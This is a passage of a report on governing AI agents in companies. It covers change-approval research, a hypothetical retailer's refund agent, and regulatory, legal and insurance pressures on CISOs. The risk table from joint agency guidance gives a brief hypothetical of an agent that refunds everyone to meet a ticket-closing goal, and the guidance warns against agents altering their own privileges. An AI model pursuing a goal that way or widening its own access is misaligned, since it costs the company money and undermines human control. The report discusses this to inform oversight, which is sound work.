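ISTARI's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* summarises an academic study of chief information officers (CIOs), who often oversee security. Companies were less likely to suffer a breach if their CIO had worked in technology before, had been in the post longer or sat on another company's board. They were more likely to suffer one if the CIO had spent a long time at the company in other roles. These results could mean that expertise protects companies, or that well-run companies hire more experienced people.

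Companies that publicly named a chief information officer were also more likely to suffer a breach. Companies that depend heavily on computers have more reason to appoint such an officer and are more likely to attract attackers, so the correlation does not show that these officers cause breaches. A good chief information security officer can also raise the number of known breaches by finding ones that a weaker officer would miss. Researchers who study banks have less of this problem, because a fall in the share price is visible regardless of how good the chief risk officer is.

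### Approving every software change

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that wrote the change. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim used surveys from 2014 to 2017 to examine whether this helps. Approval by an outside board or manager was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. It was not correlated with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in live systems. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes their conclusion that such approval "simply doesn't work" to make systems more stable.

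Teams delivered software better if they used peer review, in which a colleague checks the change, or had no approval process. Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommended combining peer review with automated tests that reject bad changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* notes that regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change. A colleague can do this. Amazon's two-reviewer rule would count as peer review if both reviewers worked on the system being changed.

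These surveys asked people in the software industry how their own teams worked and how often their changes failed. The researchers recruited respondents partly through mailing lists and social media, and did not check the answers against companies' records. They also did not assign some teams to a board and others to peer review. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes and is critical of boards, mentions that some companies set one up after a series of failures. If those companies started with a high failure rate and the board brought it down to average, the survey would show no correlation between boards and failure rates even though the board had worked.

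The change fail rate also counts all failures equally. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 changes a year would fail, and a board stops one of the failing changes, which would have shut down payments for a day. The rate falls from 5% to 4.99%, a difference no survey could detect, although the board may have saved more than it cost. The finding that outside approval slows delivery is more convincing, because waiting for a meeting takes time.

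The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined about a million technology changes at financial firms, according to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design. Change approval boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. The wiki concludes that a board with a 100% approval rate is not filtering out risk. That is likely but not certain, because teams may fix or withdraw bad changes when they know a board will review them. A better test would be to plant a bad change and see whether the board finds it.

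A separate survey is consistent with the idea that the problem comes from reviewing every change. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not correlated with availability, business results or the change fail rate. The second result is more useful because respondents may call whatever has worked for them "effective".

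### More changes with AI

The early surveys describe teams that wrote their code by hand. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of interviews and similar material. By then, 90% of respondents used AI at work, according to DORA's summary. The researchers describe AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of organisations that work well and the dysfunctions of those that don't.

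Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improved throughput, the amount of software that teams deliver, "but often at the cost of stability". Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were relative and not huge. Some of the results differed significantly from the previous year's, so treating any one year's survey as settled would be unwise.

Modest increases in the number of changes and in their failure rate multiply each other. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week and 5% fail. If AI raises those figures to 120 changes and 6%, failures rise from 5 to 7.2 a week, an increase of 44%. The team's reviewers also have 20% more to read. An outside board would be an even worse bottleneck than before, but peer review might not work as well as it did in 2017 either. Yu and colleagues found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and commented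 less over time. Automated tests apply the same checks every time, so they have become the more important part of the combination that Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommended.

### Which changes to the refund agent need the CISO

The bank studies concern who can refuse a large risk, while the software surveys concern who inspects each of many small changes. A CRO who opposes a profitable business has to resist pressure from senior colleagues, so rank and access to the board should help. Someone checking twenty lines of code mainly needs to understand the code, and a colleague on the same team usually understands it better than an executive does. A company may well need a powerful CISO but also need to have other people review most changes.

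Suppose the retailer's staff make 40 changes a month to the refund agent. Of these, 38 reword its instructions, correct a policy or fix a fault. The other two would let it do something new, such as edit loyalty accounts or pay refunds above $100 without a clerk. If a committee met once a month for two hours to approve all 40, each change would wait about two weeks on average and get three minutes of discussion. If the committee considered only the two that expand what the agent can do, each would get an hour.

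A colleague could review the other 38 changes. Before each one went live, an automated test could also run the new version on several hundred past refund requests and block the change if the agent paid one that a clerk had rightly refused.

Even a small edit, such as deleting the wrong sentence from the instructions, might make the agent approve every request it receives. With 400 requests a day and a $100 limit in the payment system, the company could lose at most $40,000 a day without a clerk's approval. Without the limit, a shop that sells $2,000 sofas could lose $800,000 a day. The team can safely handle small changes by itself only because the limit keeps their consequences small, so the CISO's authority matters most when somebody wants to raise or remove it.

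As in tiered review, the retailer should use facts that IT staff can check, rather than the sponsor's opinion, to decide which changes are small. To prevent scope creep, it could also configure the payment system to block any new permission that the CISO has not approved.

The chief operating officer could still overrule the CISO, as he did at launch. The studies of banks give limited support for letting her take such a dispute to the directors. Directors who meet once a quarter could not settle a dispute three weeks before the quarter ends, so at least one would have to be available between meetings. Until the dispute was settled, the agent could draft refunds for clerks to pay.

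## What regulators, courts and insurers demand of companies that use agents

If the retailer's directors side with the chief operating officer, the CISO has nobody left to persuade inside the company, but she may still be able to cite a law, a regulator or an insurance policy. A binding rule helps her because a sponsor can accept a business risk but not a breach of the law.

A rule also makes it more expensive to overrule the CISO. Suppose that launching the refund agent six weeks early, without the payment-system limit, saves $60,000 and leads to an expected $20,000 in bad refunds. The company then gains an expected $40,000 if the chief operating officer overrules the CISO. If a regulator could fine the company $2 million for the missing limit, overruling the CISO would still save money on average unless the chance of a fine was above 2%. A large maximum fine therefore has little effect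 if nobody expects to pay it.

The CISO can raise that chance by objecting in writing, because the company could not later claim that it didn't know. That also gives executives a reason to discourage written objections.

### Guidance from cyber security agencies and Singapore

Six agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. They sort the risks into five categories, which the table applies to the retailer.

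| Risk category | What can go wrong | Possible example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has too much access, or someone steals its credentials | A thief uses the agent's key to pay himself |
| Design and configuration | The system checks a permission once, at start-up, and not for each action | The agent keeps paying after IT withdraws its approval |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | Told to close tickets quickly, it refunds everyone |
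| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | It trusts a wrong answer from a fraud-checking agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents handle a refund, and the logs don't show which one approved it |

The agencies recommend that companies introduce agents in phases and give them more access and independence only as evaluations justify it. Each agent should have its own identity, and companies should refuse access to any agent that is not on their register. Credentials should expire when the job is done, agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. The agencies also suggest that companies consider whether simpler automation, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk than an agent.

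Until standards mature, the agencies want companies to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A sponsor with a quarterly savings target will want to put efficiency first. She is free to ignore the agencies' document, which its disclaimer describes as general material and not legal advice. The CISO can still use it to show that her requests are ordinary, and a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care might also consider it.

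Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework for agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. The framework covers companies that buy agents as well as those that build them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

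In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is small, but a retailer whose agent wrongly promises refunds to thousands of customers could face many similar claims.

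### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can get a loan. This group would probably include an agent that rejects job applications but not one that handles refunds.

A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A clerk who gets 400 approval prompts a day and has no power to stop the agent would be unlikely to meet this requirement. A company that had already moved its clerks to other work would also struggle to suspend the system. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide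 turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the regulation's date as 24 July and its effective date as 27 July. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

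The delay weakens the CISO's position because a sponsor can truthfully say that the law does not yet require what the CISO wants. It may also give sponsors a reason to launch early. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use on the starting date unless their design changes significantly, so a company that launches before then may avoid some of the duties.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the deferral leaves in place the transparency duty on providers whose systems deal directly with people. The refund agent's vendor would still have to make sure that European customers know they are dealing with AI. This duty protects customers from being misled but does not limit what the agent can pay.

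### Named managers in British finance

Under Britain's senior managers regime, a bank must record which senior manager is responsible for each area. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible, but only if it can show that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

The regulatory regime for financial firms covers their use of agents because it covers everything they do. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for their obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).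 Firms have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation.

What counts as reasonable steps is less clear. A parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the regime unchanged. *AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

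When standards are vague about how much testing is enough, a cautious executive may ask for more, while a confident one may settle for what has already been done.

One technology executive has already paid a fine under the regime. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main IT supplier properly. The bank had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who approves an agent because the vendor says it is safe would be making a similar mistake. Still, the fine came five years after the failure, so it may not do much to deter a manager under pressure to deliver this quarter.

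### Australia's prudential regulator

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025, it examined how some of the largest were using AI, and on 30 April 2026 it sent its conclusions to the whole industry.

APRA (2026) found that boards were keenly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many directors lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about its risks. Boards also relied too much on vendors' presentations. Firms had not adapted their login and access systems to AI agents, and the volume of AI-assisted software was straining their checks on software changes. Many firms relied on written policies or after-the-fact detection to deal with staff using AI tools outside approved controls, rather than on technical limits that would prevent it.

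APRA now expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools, involve people in high-risk decisions, control what agents can access, and assess security before launch and throughout an agent's life. Boards should set clear triggers for action when AI doesn't work as expected. At the retailer, for example, the directors could decide in advance that the agent goes back to only drafting refunds if staff reverse more than 1% of its payments in a week. The chief operating officer would then have to ask the board to change its decision if he or she wanted the agent to keep making payments.

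The regulator says it is not proposing additional requirements at this stage, but it threatens stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks. It can do this because its existing standards on risk management and information security are binding. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the new expectations go well beyond the wording of those standards. They work for a law firm that advises on compliance, so they have some interest in that reading. If they are right, a sponsor could dispute whether a particular expectation is a legal duty, but she would have to do so with her own regulator.

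APRA's letter also warns that failing to embrace AI may put a business at a strategic disadvantage, and a sponsor could quote that warning back to the CISO.

### Effective challenge at American banks

American bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for the kind of objection that the retailer's CISO raised without success. It means critical analysis by experts who can get a bank to change a model, which is a statistical tool that produces estimates such as the risk that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says these experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

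The retailer's CISO has the expertise to assess the agent's access and gets no bonus for launching it. But she lacks standing. The chief operating officer approved the launch without the limit she asked for. A company could check whether its own reviewers have standing by asking which projects they have changed or stopped over a sponsor's objection.

The idea of effective challenge dates from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, and mentioned pay as one way to support the right incentives. On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced it with a version that lists independence instead of incentives, though the new version warns banks about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them.

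The new guidance also says that a bank should normally validate a model before using it, but that an "urgent business need" may justify using it first. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. This is better than the retailer's promise to narrow the agent's access next quarter, because any restrictions apply from launch. The exception is still easy to abuse, since almost any sponsor can call a deadline urgent.

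The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from this guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their own risk management. The guidance is also not binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. A bank's CISO can apply effective challenge to an agent, but she can't tell a sponsor that the regulators require it.

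The Federal Reserve and two other regulators have been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). An examiner's question can matter even without a written rule, because somebody at the bank has to prepare an answer.

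State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have put more in writing. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. A sponsor has less reason to worry about examiners' questions if examiners seldom criticise banks.

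### Security chiefs in court

Two American cases have made security chiefs worry about their own liability. Neither involved an AI agent.

In 2016, hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's then chief executive, although evidence at the trial indicated that he knew about the payment.

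The second case concerned SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into government agencies and businesses. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about its security. In July 2024, the judge dismissed most of the claims, including the SEC's attempt to treat weak cyber security as a failure of accounting controls. He let the SEC continue with claims about a statement on the company's website that allegedly overstated the quality of its access controls and password rules. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again.

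Some people think cases like these give a CISO more leverage, because she can tell a sponsor that she will not risk prosecution to meet a launch date. Others think the cases expose her to blame for decisions she had no power to refuse.

The facts support the first view mainly where a CISO has to make a statement. Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach, and the surviving claims against Brown concerned what SolarWinds told the public. If the retailer wants to assure customers that its payment system limits every refund, the CISO has a strong reason to withhold approval until that is true. Sponsors often need such statements to win customers or satisfy auditors, so her refusal could delay a launch even if her security objection could not.

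The second view is more accurate for decisions about what an agent may access. Neither case gave security chiefs a right to block a deployment. Brown also spent two years as a defendant, though no court found him liable. The SEC had cited internal presentations in which he warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. A CISO could conclude that it is safer not to write such warnings down, which would leave the company with less information about its risks. It would be better to record the warnings and correct the public statement, but the CISO may need the consent of the executives who overruled her.

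The British regime avoids much of this problem by holding the manager in charge of the area liable. At a bank, that would often be the chief operating officer, who can also overrule the CISO. He then has a personal reason to read her objection before he approves the launch. The regime does not cover the retailer, so it wouldn't help there.

### Insurance exclusions and conditions

Insurers can also make an override more expensive by refusing to cover the resulting losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.

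These forms would make little difference to cover for the refund agent's most likely mistakes, because general liability policies don't normally pay for a company's own financial losses, such as refunds to the wrong people. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is meant for policies that cover directors, officers and professional services. It excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, including claims over inadequate AI policies or promises made by a customer service chatbot. Directors who learn that their own cover has this gap may take more interest in what the agent can do.

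But an exclusion this broad applies to careful and careless companies alike, so a retailer that built the payment-system limit would have no more cover than one that didn't. The retailer would still have some reason to build the limit, because it would have fewer losses to pay for, but the insurer would not reward it for doing so.

Insurance conditions give companies a reason to adopt controls. Cyber insurers already ask applicants whether they use multi-factor login, and a wrong answer can lose a company its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, arguing that the company had claimed to use multi-factor login much more widely than it did. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. If an insurer asked whether a technical limit caps what each agent can pay, someone at the retailer would have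 to sign a truthful answer before the policy renewed. The sponsor could not easily dismiss that deadline, because it would affect the whole company's cover.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT which found that standard policies leave significant gaps for AI. According to the report, American lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, so a large percentage rise was almost inevitable. The rise may explain why insurers are nervous, but a retailer can't use it to estimate its own risk of being sued. Gallagher Re may also benefit from the report's findings, because brokers earn money when companies buy additional cover.

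### Whether companies deploy agents differently

There is very little evidence that any of these measures has changed how companies deploy agents. The best information comes from APRA, because it examined firms that already had binding duties. Most of them recognised that the existing standards applied to AI, but few had acted on this, and their reviews and audits often lagged behind deployment. Binding rules alone were evidently not enough, at least when they did not mention agents and nobody had yet enforced them on AI.

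APRA chose which firms to examine and did not publish how many had each weakness. Its review had no comparison group, so the firms might have been even less careful without the standards. The review also took place before the letter, so it cannot show whether the letter worked.

The other measures are even harder to judge. The joint guidance and the British statements on agents are only months old, and the European duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. Illumio's survey found that safeguards often came after deployment, but many of those deployments may predate the guidance. The OCC's order forced Capital One to assess risks before changing its technology, but it came only after a breach.

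APRA could produce better evidence by going back to the same firms. It has asked them to keep an inventory of their AI tools, so it could count how many agents have an enforced limit on their access and how many were deployed before their security assessment, and find out who approved the exceptions. If it repeated this a year later, and had supervised some firms more closely than others in the meantime, it could also see whether the closer supervision made a difference.
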